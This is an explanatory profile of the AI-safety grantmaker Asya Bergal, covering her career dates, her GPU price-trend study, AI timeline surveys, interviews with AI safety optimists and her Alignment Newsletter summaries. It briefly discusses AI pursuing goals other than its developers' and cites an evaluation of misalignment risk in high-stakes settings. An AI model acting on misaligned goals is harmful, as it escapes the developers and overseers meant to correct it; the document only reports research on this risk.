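# Asya Bergal: from AI Impacts researcher to AI safety grantmaker

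## Education, early jobs and the dates of each role

Asya Bergal makes grants for work on the risks of advanced AI, and previously researched how fast AI was progressing. She is an Associate Program Officer at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. From 2021 to 2023 she also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, which is much smaller.

### The organisations she worked for

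AI Impacts, where Bergal did her research, is a small group that studies when advanced AI may arrive and what it may do. It focuses on human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Its researchers gather evidence on one question at a time, such as how soon human-level AI might come, how much notice people would have of disruptive change, or what would happen to the economy. They publish the results as web pages that they intend to keep revising, and they write for AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers. The group now lists one researcher, its co-founder Katja Grace, and two people in support roles. It also lists eighteen past contributors, including Bergal, but doesn't say when any of them worked there.

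The Long-Term Future Fund came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry about global catastrophic risks, disasters that could do grave harm worldwide, such as a severe pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. The fund made mostly small grants to reduce those risks, especially those from AI. It was one of several funds under a parent organisation, EA Funds, and ran on donations. A handful of fund managers, usually part-time and led by a chair, evaluated the applications. From 2017 until it closed in August 2026, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was roughly $42,000.

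Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became an independent organisation in June 2017. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, announcing that its mission would stay the same and that it wanted to help more funders increase their impact (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In a press release that day, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. That is over a hundred times what the Long-Term Future Fund ever paid out, though the money went to many causes besides AI, including global health and farm animal welfare. Bergal works in the part of the organisation that does capacity building. Its grants bring people and organisations into a field and support them, rather than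 paying for the research itself.

### Degree and early jobs

Bergal has a BA from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her Coefficient Giving staff page, *Asya Bergal*, gives the subject as "Computer Science and Engineering", as does *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research (2021)* (Romero, 2021), which introduced her as a new Open Philanthropy employee. EA Funds had called it "Computer Science" a few months earlier, as had the moderator Aaron Pang when he introduced her 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*. These are almost certainly the same degree, since all four sources describe a BA from MIT. The longer name is safer to use because her employer has used it since June 2021. None of the four sources gives the year she graduated.

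The fullest list of her early jobs dates from 23 March 2021, when EA Funds announced its new fund managers. Writing under their user names on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Jonas_ and SamDeere (2021), in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, named three:

- trader and software engineer for Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm
- Fall Research Analyst at Open Philanthropy
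- research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University

Jonas_ and SamDeere gave no dates for these roles and may not have listed them in the order she held them. When Pang introduced the 2020 talk, he said that Bergal had worked for Alameda and as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy since graduating, so she had held both jobs by then. The word "Fall" gives the season of the analyst job but not the year. Pang did not mention the fellowship, perhaps because it came after the talk or because his introduction was short. It was over by March 2021, when Jonas_ and SamDeere listed it among the things she had done "previously".

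Her later employer has published a less detailed version of this history. Romero and the current staff page mention only AI Impacts and a period as "a trader and software engineer at a cryptocurrency hedge fund". The firm must be Alameda, because the two job titles exactly match those in the EA Funds biography and no biography lists a second job in cryptocurrency. Romero was already leaving the firm unnamed in June 2021.

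The staff page omits the fellowship and the analyst job. Leaving out the analyst job is slightly odd, because it was at Open Philanthropy, which Bergal rejoined in 2021.

### The dates of each role

Bergal's grantmaking roles have the firmest dates, largely because she recorded some of them herself. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), she writes that she became a fund manager in June 2020 and chair in February 2021. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) describes a plan to separate EA Funds from Open Philanthropy, under which she would step down as chair in October 2023.

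Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, according to both Romero and the current staff page. She started as a Program Associate, and her title has changed at least twice since. By May 2025 she was a Senior Program Associate, according to the staff list on Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. As of August 2026 the staff page lists her as Associate Program Officer, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. The organisation has not published the dates of these two promotions, so only the latest possible date for each is known.

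The early jobs have no start dates, and her role at AI Impacts is only partly dated. The earliest dated record of her there is an interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah on 6 August 2019, which AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019).

| Role | Start | End | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader and software engineer, Alameda Research | Not stated | By 2020 | Jonas_ and SamDeere; introduction to Bergal's 2020 talk |
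| Fall Research Analyst, Open Philanthropy | Not stated | By 2020 | Jonas_ and SamDeere; introduction to Bergal's 2020 talk |
| Research fellow, Centre for the Governance of AI | Not stated | By March 2021 | Jonas_ and SamDeere |
| Researcher, AI Impacts | By August 2019 | March or April 2021 (inferred) | AI Impacts; Jonas_ and SamDeere; Romero |
| Head of operations, AI Impacts | By 2020 | Not stated | Introduction to Bergal's 2020 talk |
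| Fund manager, Long-Term Future Fund | June 2020 | February 2021, on becoming chair | *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* |
| Chair, Long-Term Future Fund | February 2021 | October 2023 (planned) | *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*; *EA Funds organisational update* |
| Program Associate, Open Philanthropy | April 2021 | By May 2025 | Romero; Open Philanthropy |
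| Senior Program Associate, Open Philanthropy | By May 2025 | By August 2026 | Open Philanthropy; Coefficient Giving |
| Associate Program Officer, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, Coefficient Giving | By August 2026 | Current | Coefficient Giving |

Bergal was working with AI Impacts by autumn 2019 at the latest, and very probably by August, although some online databases have her starting in 2020. The group's blog carries a post under her name, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019), dated 31 October 2019. The evidence for August is the transcript of the Shah interview, which lists her affiliation as AI Impacts. The label seems deliberate, since another interviewer, Sara Haxhia, is listed as an independent researcher, but AI Impacts last updated the page in September 2020 and could have changed the label then. It is unclear how much earlier she began. The databases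 may give 2020 because she produced most of her work that year. The list of 2020 work that AI Impacts (2020) published in December names her as a primary author on several projects, including the one on trends in hardware prices.

The date she left AI Impacts was not announced either, but it can be placed within a few months. Jonas_ and SamDeere wrote on 23 March 2021 that she "works as a researcher at AI Impacts" and had recently accepted a role at Open Philanthropy. She started there in April, and by June Romero was describing AI Impacts as a previous job. The operations role is much less certain because only Pang mentions it. About nine months after Pang did so, Jonas_ and SamDeere called her only a researcher. She may have handed the operations work to someone else by then, or they may have left it out to save space.

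Bergal says she became chair in February 2021. EA Funds finished its selection process that month, having started in December 2020, but did not announce the appointment until 23 March. The appointment was for two years, with the first round of grants, in March and April 2021, as a trial period. Her term would therefore have ended in early 2023, but she was still chair that summer.

The best available date for the end of her role as chair is October 2023, the month she planned to leave. She announced the decision in an EA Forum post, published as abergal and dated 2 August 2023, which opens with the words "I'm stepping down as chair". She was still in the role then, because later in the post she describes her plans for her "remaining time as chair", which fits an October exit. Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, later listed Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, as the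 fund's temporary manager during a search for a new chair. This confirms that she had left but doesn't show when.

Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund for two and a half years, from April 2021 to the autumn of 2023, while working at Open Philanthropy. Her EA Forum profile, under the username abergal, dates from that period. It lists her as a Program Associate at Open Philanthropy and chair of the fund, with her time split equally between AI and building the effective altruism community. Both titles and the employer's name are now out of date.

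After leaving the chair she remained an adviser to the fund, but it is unclear for how long or how much she did. In May 2026 the EA Funds team page listed her as an adviser to the Long-Term Future Fund, with "Open Philanthropy" as her affiliation. Open Philanthropy had been renamed Coefficient Giving six months earlier, and the page also gave the old name as the affiliation of Lewis Bollard, an adviser to the Animal Welfare Fund. The page was evidently not fully up to date, so her entry is weak evidence that she was still advising the fund that spring.

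The fund the role belonged to has since closed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its managers announced that they were stepping back and shutting it down, and EA Funds launched a successor with a new team. Both announcements came out on 11 August 2026, the date on the EA Forum's entry for the *Transformative AI Fund*. As of November 2026, the old fund's page, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, no longer lists any advisers. It has only a closure notice and links to the new fund and to an archived version of the page.

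## Research on hardware prices and the pace of AI progress

At AI Impacts, Bergal mostly measured trends that might help people guess when human-level AI will arrive. In its review of 2020, AI Impacts names her as the only primary author of three pages on hardware trends, a page on surveys of AI researchers and a page on how long mathematical conjectures stay open. She shared credit for two larger projects, a set of interviews with researchers who were optimistic about AI safety and a study of discontinuous progress in history.

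Discontinuous progress is a sudden jump in a technology, equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Bergal, Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa and Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past jumps to help judge whether AI might make one. According to AI Impacts, the project had covered 37 technological trends by April 2020, from bridge spans to chess programs. The review credits all four with the whole project, so it is unclear which trends Bergal worked on.

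Bergal drew on the result later that year, when someone asked her about it after a talk. She said the investigation suggested that a jump in AI was unlikely, though she did not rule one out. She said that if progress is continuous and human-level AI arrives within 20 years, a period of steep exponential growth should come first, so people who see no such growth should expect a longer wait.

### The GPU price study

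Bergal's best-known hardware page is probably AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), since later researchers compared their own results with it. In it, she estimated how fast graphics processing units (GPUs) had been getting cheaper for a given speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Developers train most AI systems on GPUs, so as this price falls, the same budget buys a larger training run.

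She started with 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs between 2011 and early 2020, taken from Passmark, a website that lists GPU prices over time. She adjusted the prices for inflation, then divided each one by the chip's theoretical peak speed, a manufacturer's figure that real programs may not reach.

GPUs occasionally appeared at very low prices for a short time, apparently because a seller had one or two to get rid of. Such bargains have no effect on AI progress, so Bergal removed the cheapest 5% of the data in each period of 10 or 30 days. She then took the cheapest remaining hardware in each period and fitted an exponential curve, which assumes that the price falls by the same percentage every year. A straight line also fitted fairly well, but she preferred the exponential because earlier progress in hardware had been exponential.

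The answer depended heavily on the type of operation. Single-precision operations store each number in 32 bits. Half-precision operations use 16, which is less exact but often good enough for AI. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. This operation is important in training neural networks, and the chipmaker Nvidia had recently added components called Tensor Cores that do only fused multiply-adds.

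| Operation | Price fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall (95% confidence interval) | Time for price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-precision | 13% | 17 years (16.3 to 18.1) | 5.1 years |
| Half-precision | 21% | 10 years (8.8 to 11) | 3.0 years |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 40% | 4.5 years (4 to 5.2), which Bergal rounded to 5 | 1.4 to 1.5 years |

The halving times follow from the tenfold times. A price that falls tenfold in 17 years halves in about 5.1 years (17 × log₁₀ 2).

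Bergal checked her results by repeating the analysis with release prices, the prices manufacturers suggest when a GPU first goes on sale. These fell faster, by a factor of ten in 12.5, 8 and 4 years. She still preferred the Passmark figures because old GPUs keep getting cheaper after release and buyers benefit from that. She also offered a $20 bounty in a Facebook group to anyone who could find a cheaper chip she had missed in the release data, but nobody claimed it.

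She also checked whether cryptocurrency miners had distorted the trend by pushing up GPU prices in 2017. Stopping the single-precision data at the end of 2016 only changed the estimated time for a tenfold fall from 17 years to 16. For half-precision, the page gives a fall of 14% a year and a tenfold fall in about 8 years, but a tenfold fall at that rate takes about 15. One of the two numbers must be wrong, so the half-precision check is not much use.

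The study has many caveats. Nearly all of its results rely on one source of prices, Passmark, which seems to collect them only from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. None of the data shows how many GPUs were for sale at each price. Bergal also did not know how close these prices were to the bulk prices companies pay, which she thought might matter more. She left out the costs of electricity and cloud rental. She warned that half-precision performance might have improved quickly only because designers were giving it more space on the chip, which cannot go on forever.

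Her page on memory chips shows that such trends can change. AI Impacts reported that the price of a gigabyte fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, but much more slowly after 2010.

### Later estimates

In 2022 the research group Epoch AI published a larger study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. It found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. This means the price of a given speed halved in the same time, about twice as fast as in Bergal's single-precision trend.

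Epoch AI has since estimated the trend for AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025. The average dollar bought 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The three studies measured different things, so their figures of 5.1, 2.46 and 1.7 years don't show that progress has accelerated or that Bergal was wrong.

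| | Bergal, 2020 | Epoch AI, 2022 | Epoch AI, newer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 352 GPUs on sale from 2011 to 2020 | 470 GPU models released from 2006 to 2021 | 24 AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 |
| What the trend follows | The cheapest hardware on sale, without the lowest 5% | All models, counted equally | The average dollar spent |
| Measure of speed | Single-precision operations | Single-precision operations | Peak operations multiplied by the bits in each number |
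| Doubling time | 5.1 years | 2.46 years | 1.7 years |

Much of the gap between the first two seems to come from the choice of hardware and prices. Bergal followed the best deal at each moment, while Epoch AI's main figure is an average across models. When Epoch AI looked only at the GPU with the best performance per dollar in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years, much closer to the figure of about 3.8 years implied by Bergal's release prices. Differences in the years and GPUs covered could plausibly explain the rest. Bergal suspected that many GPUs were missing from her release-price list.

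The newer estimate differs more because it covers specialised AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. It is probably fairest to compare its halving time of 1.7 years with Bergal's fused multiply-add figure of about 1.5 years, since AI chips get most of their speed from that kind of operation. In a five-year forecast, the computing power a dollar buys would roughly double under her single-precision trend and increase tenfold under her fused multiply-add trend.

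There are reasons not to give her too much credit for this. Epoch AI criticised the fused multiply-add estimate for relying on only nine data points, which it considered too few to support a precise rate. The newer estimate also has problems, since Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

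Epoch AI's 2022 comparison table also gives different numbers for Bergal's study. It puts a tenfold improvement at 14.7 years rather than 17 for single precision, and at 6.1 years rather than 5 for fused multiply-add. It dates the study to 2019, probably because of the title. Epoch AI doesn't explain the differences. Both of its figures fall outside Bergal's published confidence intervals, so her page is the better source.

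More recent work supports a fast rate for the chips AI companies use. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that half-precision speed doubled every 1.43 years and single-precision speed every 1.67 years. Because release prices also doubled about every five years, performance per dollar would have doubled every 2 to 2.5 years.

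### Surveys and mathematical conjectures

Hardware is only one input to AI progress. Bergal also tried two ways of estimating how long the research itself might take.

The first used surveys that asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level performance. If a researcher thinks the field has covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, then at that rate the whole distance should take 200 years, of which 180 remain. In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Bergal applied this method to two surveys and got very different results. An informal survey of about 15 experts by the economist Robin Hanson implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, with 107 usable responses, implied 36 years.

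Experience seems to explain part of the gap. Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their subfield. When Bergal applied the same filter to the 2016 survey, the median rose to 142 years, although only eight people were left. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied a median of 24 years.

Her explanation was that most of the progress was recent. A veteran who averages over 20 years includes a long slow period that a newcomer has not seen. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was speeding up. If that acceleration continued, all of these estimates would be too long. Bergal also mentioned the possibility that newcomers overrate recent progress. The method also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but AI could become general before that or need subfields that do not exist yet.

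The second approach used the time it takes to settle mathematical conjectures to estimate how long open problems in AI theory might take to solve. This might be a reasonable starting guess if the two kinds of problem are similar. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used a list of conjectures that AI Impacts had collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. Many were still open, so she used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that can include cases that have not yet ended.

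The data fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which she rounded to about 100. By that estimate, about half of notable conjectures remain open a century after someone poses them. An exponential curve also implies that age makes no difference, so a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be resolved in the next decade as a new one. That chance is about 7% with a half-life of 100 years (1 − 2^(−10/100)) and about 6% with 117.

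Bergal thought several biases probably distorted the result. People may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. But very hard problems may become famous because they are hard, which would make it look too long. In 2026 AI departed from this slow historical pace. It proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November.

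### The 2020 talk

Bergal brought much of this research together in her 2020 talk, which asked whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%. If it was, people worried about AI would have more time to reform institutions and build a broad movement, and there would be less need for altruistic people with technical skills to go into machine learning. She also worried that people would stop listening to warnings about AI if the movement predicted human-level AI sooner than it arrived.

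Bergal examined three reasons for thinking that the chance was so low. One was that experts disagree that human-level AI could come soon. She didn't find this convincing, because the 2016 survey put the chance within 20 years well above 5%, and the answers changed a lot with the wording of the question. Even the most experienced researchers did not clearly rule it out, given how much their estimates depended on the slow years. By the end she was "pretty skeptical" of expert surveys, though she still thought they were a reasonable place to start.

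She took the second reason, limits on compute, more seriously. The AI company OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 11.5 a year from 2012 to 2018. This was mainly because developers were spending far more, and better chips explained only a small part of it. Bergal estimated that GPU performance per dollar had grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year from 2012 to 2016, and then by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year as companies designed hardware for deep learning.

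That could not continue for long. The most expensive run in 2018 cost around $10 million. If spending alone had to keep up the trend, the cost of the largest run would have been:

- $115 million in 2019
- $1.3 billion in 2020
- $15 billion in 2021
- $175 billion in 2022

Spending would pass $200 billion after just over four years. Bergal chose that figure as a ceiling because it was about 1% of US GDP, an amount she could imagine being spent if governments became very interested in AI. After that, most growth in compute would have to come from improvements in hardware, and even her most generous estimate for those, 3 times a year, was far below 11.5 times a year. She concluded that growth in compute would probably slow.

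She was much less sure that AI progress would slow with it, because better algorithms might make up for the missing compute. She thought the next five years would be informative.

The third reason was that current methods might not be good enough. Some computer scientists argued that neural networks could never learn the causal models that human reasoning relies on, or that nobody could collect enough data to train them. Bergal said she lacked the expertise to judge these arguments but did not think there was enough evidence to accept them. Others thought neural networks could work in principle but would prove too difficult in practice, for instance because investors might lose interest once AI had automated the easy tasks. Bergal thought a lot depended on whether AI had to automate jobs one at a time, which would be slow, or whether a general system could come first and then automate many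 of them.

She declined to answer the 5% question. She said her views still varied "wildly" as she found new evidence, and that she hoped they would settle soon.

### How the forecasts have fared

Bergal was right that compute could not keep growing 11.5 times a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that AI's demand for compute doubles every 6 to 10 months, or grows between 2.3 and 4 times a year. Over six years, the old rate would multiply compute by more than two million, and the newer rates by roughly 150 to 4,100. Some of the gap may come from which models each study counted, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so large.

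Spending did not reach her ceiling either, at least not for a single training run. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion for all the AI chips it tracked in 2025, including those for running AI as well as training it. That is about what the old trend would have required for one training run in 2022. Still, it was five times the 2023 total of $39 billion, after inflation. Under the third argument, investors were expected to lose interest, but they had not done so by then.

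Her caution about hardware looks justified. The 49% annual improvement in AI chips is at the bottom of the range she gave for 2016 to 2020, and not far above the 40% a year she associated with Moore's law, the long-run trend in ordinary computer chips. She had expected the gains from specialised chips to run out eventually and progress to return to roughly that 40% rate.

She left open whether slower growth in compute would slow AI progress. So far it has not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a broad index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and estimates that the change came in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

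Some of the best evidence on the role of compute comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to use this measure to help set limits on AI development. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

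According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's explanation was that algorithms had improved so quickly that they had come to dominate the growth in capabilities. Bergal had raised this as a possibility. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.5, so the improvement must have come mainly from later training.

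Compute still matters. Reinforcement learning and the experiments that lead to better algorithms also use it, and Kaplan still called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But the size of one training run has become a poor guide to the resulting model's capability. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the statement.

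Bergal's 20-year period ends in 2040. None of this evidence establishes a date for human-level AI, but the case for a chance below 5% by then is much weaker than it was in 2020. The most measurable part of that case was the limit on compute, and AI progress sped up even though growth in compute slowed.

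## Interviews with AI safety optimists and writing for the Alignment Newsletter

While Bergal was estimating when human-level AI might arrive, she also studied whether it would be safe. In 2019 she and Robert Long, a colleague at AI Impacts, led interviews with researchers who were fairly optimistic that it would be. AI Impacts' *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* describes the project, which explored arguments for safety by default, the view that advanced AI will probably be safe without extra effort from people worried about catastrophe.

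They spoke to five people:

- Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI
- Rohin Shah, a PhD student at Berkeley who ran the Alignment Newsletter
- Adam Gleave, another Berkeley PhD student, who later joined Bergal at the Long-Term Future Fund
- Robin Hanson, the economist whose informal survey she used in her work on timelines

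*Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) says only that the interviewees were prominent and relatively optimistic, and that some worked in AI safety and some didn't. Bergal's interviewees included no pessimists, so the interviews can show why some researchers were optimistic, but not how common optimism was or how well their arguments would survive criticism.

The interviewers had meant to ask only about reasons for optimism, but ended up also asking when human-level AI would arrive, whether current techniques could produce it, and what safety work was worth doing.

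They hadn't planned to publish any of it. When a reader asked for the audio, Bergal, posting as abergal, declined because the interviewees needed a chance to edit the transcripts first. The published transcripts may therefore differ a little from what people said.

### What the optimists believed

Shah summarised four of the interviews, including his own but not Davis's, in issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter. The issue came out about five months after his interview, so around January 2020.

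| Interviewee | Main reason for optimism | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The argument for catastrophe could fail at several points, and one failure is enough | AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10% |
| Shah | People will see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants AI with the wrong goals | About a 90% chance that AI causes no existential catastrophe, even without extra work by longtermists |
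| Gleave | AI researchers will work on safety once it stops seeming premature, and will have better tools by then | About a 10% chance that safety is as hard as a caricature of the pessimists' view suggests |
| Hanson | Progress in most fields is gradual, so human-level AI is probably centuries away | No probability, but perhaps a hundred people should pay attention to the problem now |

An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. Longtermists give great weight to that future. The estimates measure different things, but they show how misleading the phrase "safety by default" can be, since a 10% chance of existential catastrophe is very high by most standards. Christiano thought a concerted effort could halve the expected loss, to 5%, which made AI safety very valuable to work on. Gleave also supported more safety work.

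Christiano argued that few things could each reduce the value of the future by 10%, because otherwise there would be no value left. Readers of the EA Forum version objected that several serious risks can coexist. Ten independent 10% risks, for example, would still leave about 35% of the value (0.9¹⁰).

Bergal's October 2019 post described Shah's estimate of a 90% chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention as "unusually large". After a reader questioned that description, she explained that it was a personal impression from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were worried about AI risk, and said she would be interested in data. Her April 2020 post gives no estimate of her own.

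According to a note in the transcript, Shah's 90% estimate considered only AI systems that pursue goals other than ours, not other existential risks from AI. He later said that he might have answered 80% or 95% on another day.

His answer depended heavily on AI progressing gradually. If AI advanced in a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was much less sure of that number. This fits his overall estimate of 10% only if he thought a jump was at most about 14% likely (10 ÷ 70).

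Some researchers have since moved towards estimates like his. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

### Bergal's three conclusions

Bergal's first conclusion was that the optimists mostly expected AI to develop gradually and people to fix problems as they appeared. She wrote that all five seemed to expect gradual progress, although Davis is the only one her notes do not quote or link to.

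Shah connected the two expectations by arguing that if AI improves in small steps, it should fail in minor ways before it can fail catastrophically, and developers can learn from the minor failures. A sudden jump could take away that chance. The project on discontinuous progress gave this part of the argument some support.

It is harder to know whether developers would really learn, or just patch the symptom and release the system again. Bergal thought this was a major source of disagreement with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. She had the impression that MIRI's researchers expected rapid, possibly sudden progress and thought developers would have incentives to apply quick fixes.

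She suggested looking for recent cases of technology companies fixing software problems at the expense of short-term profit. Shah and Christiano both said evidence about how institutions handle such problems could change their minds. Gleave already had doubts, as he thought AI researchers had become almost "obsessed with producing flashy results" and would give reliability little attention until they faced strong outside or commercial pressure.

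The evidence from 2026 is not very reassuring. In its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that Anthropic's models probably posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training.

Her second conclusion was that much of the reasoning wasn't technical, even though most of the interviewees were. Her examples were the claims that AI researchers will stop and correct broken systems, and that AI advances through many small improvements, with no sudden insight. Her instinct was to defer to safety researchers about human-level AI, but she thought economists or sociologists might be better judges of these claims, or neuroscientists for the second.

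Shah's own account supports her. He had technical arguments, such as that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning look more like a collection of rules of thumb than a machine pursuing one clear objective, but he wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that they did little to make him optimistic. Most of his optimism came from expecting warning signs that researchers would not ignore, and from thinking the arguments for AI risk had gaps. This limits how much weight the interviews deserve, because an expert in machine learning is not necessarily an expert in how companies behave under commercial pressure.

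Third, Bergal found that people who disagreed about AI risk rarely engaged with one another. The interviewees brought this up without being asked:

- Gleave said it bothered him that he didn't know why others had reached different conclusions.
- Shah had no clear picture of why MIRI expected AI to advance so fast.
- Christiano thought that even people who tried hard to understand MIRI's view mostly failed.
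- Hanson said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had debated with him early on, but that Yudkowsky and others stopped engaging with critics once they had funding and recognition.

Hanson suggested that the interviewers apply for money to hold an event where the two sides could talk. Interviewing pessimists as well would have been a smaller step in that direction. Without those interviews, Bergal had to rely on her own impression of what MIRI's researchers thought.

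### "AGI in a vulnerable world"

Nine days before she published those conclusions, Bergal had described a way that AI could go badly wrong even if the leading developers were careful. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considers what would happen if a very large number of people could build dangerous human-level AI before anyone could build a safe version. She thought this was particularly likely under four conditions:

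- Safe AI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AI.
- Progress depends more on software than on compute.
- Individuals quickly gain access to more compute, and unsafe AI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AI is.
- Organisations can't keep their software secret for long, because their security is poor or because others will go as far as extortion to get it.

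She also described a related danger, that someone might build safe AI first but be unable to use it to protect the world from unsafe AI that others built soon afterwards.

She reasoned from the state of machine learning in 2020, when large organisations made most of the advances but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers shared their work openly, and a company that became more secretive might find it harder to recruit them. She doubted that large organisations could protect their software from a determined, well-funded thief. If individuals then gained much more compute, dangerous AI could spread quickly.

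This is a problem for the optimists' argument, because fixing problems as they appear works best when a few developers control the technology and all want to fix them. If thousands of people can build the same system, some may not bother.

The post is short and tentative. Bergal gives no probability and no data on how far behind the smaller teams were. She was unsure whether the scenario was distinct from other AI risks or neglected, though she suspected people paid more attention to arms races among a few developers. She asked readers for feedback on this and on what society could do, and suggested investing in information security and secrecy.

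Her condition about software looks more plausible now that better algorithms account for so much of AI's progress. But finding those algorithms still takes a lot of compute, which makes it harder for individuals to keep up.

### The Alignment Newsletter

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly publication that summarised new papers and posts on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Summaries often included the summariser's opinion. The first issue came out on 9 April 2018, according to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018). By September 2019 the newsletter had eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid, and a formal application process, according to *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley group where Shah was studying. It had more than 2,600 subscribers by May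 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page.

In March 2021 Jonas_ and SamDeere wrote that Bergal "occasionally writes" for the Alignment Newsletter. The only signed contributions that have turned up are four summaries in two issues, three of them with her opinion, and one draft. All are about the pace of AI progress or the computing power it requires.

The earliest is the draft of a planned summary, which Bergal posted on 20 September 2020 beneath *New report on how much computational power it takes* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOPS was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Bergal praised the clarity of his reasoning and wrote that she didn't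 disagree with any of his estimates, though she had not yet read the full report. It is unclear which issue included her summary.

Issue 125 of the Alignment Newsletter, from late 2020, has three summaries signed "Asya". The main one covers a paper on scaling laws by Tom Henighan, Kaplan and others. They trained models on images, video and mathematics problems, and measured the models' loss (lower is better). In every case, the loss was a constant plus a term that shrank as a power of compute. The constant represents the randomness in the data that no model can predict.

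They also found that the best model size for a given compute budget grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.7. With ten times as much compute, a developer should therefore make the model about five times larger (10^0.7) and train it on about twice as much data (10^0.3).

Bergal was surprised that the same exponent worked for such different kinds of data. Her main question was what a lower loss meant for the tasks people care about. She was very unsure whether any model of this kind would transform the world, even with 100,000 times more compute. Her question turned out to be a good one, because the Claude Sonnet models later improved with almost no change in loss.

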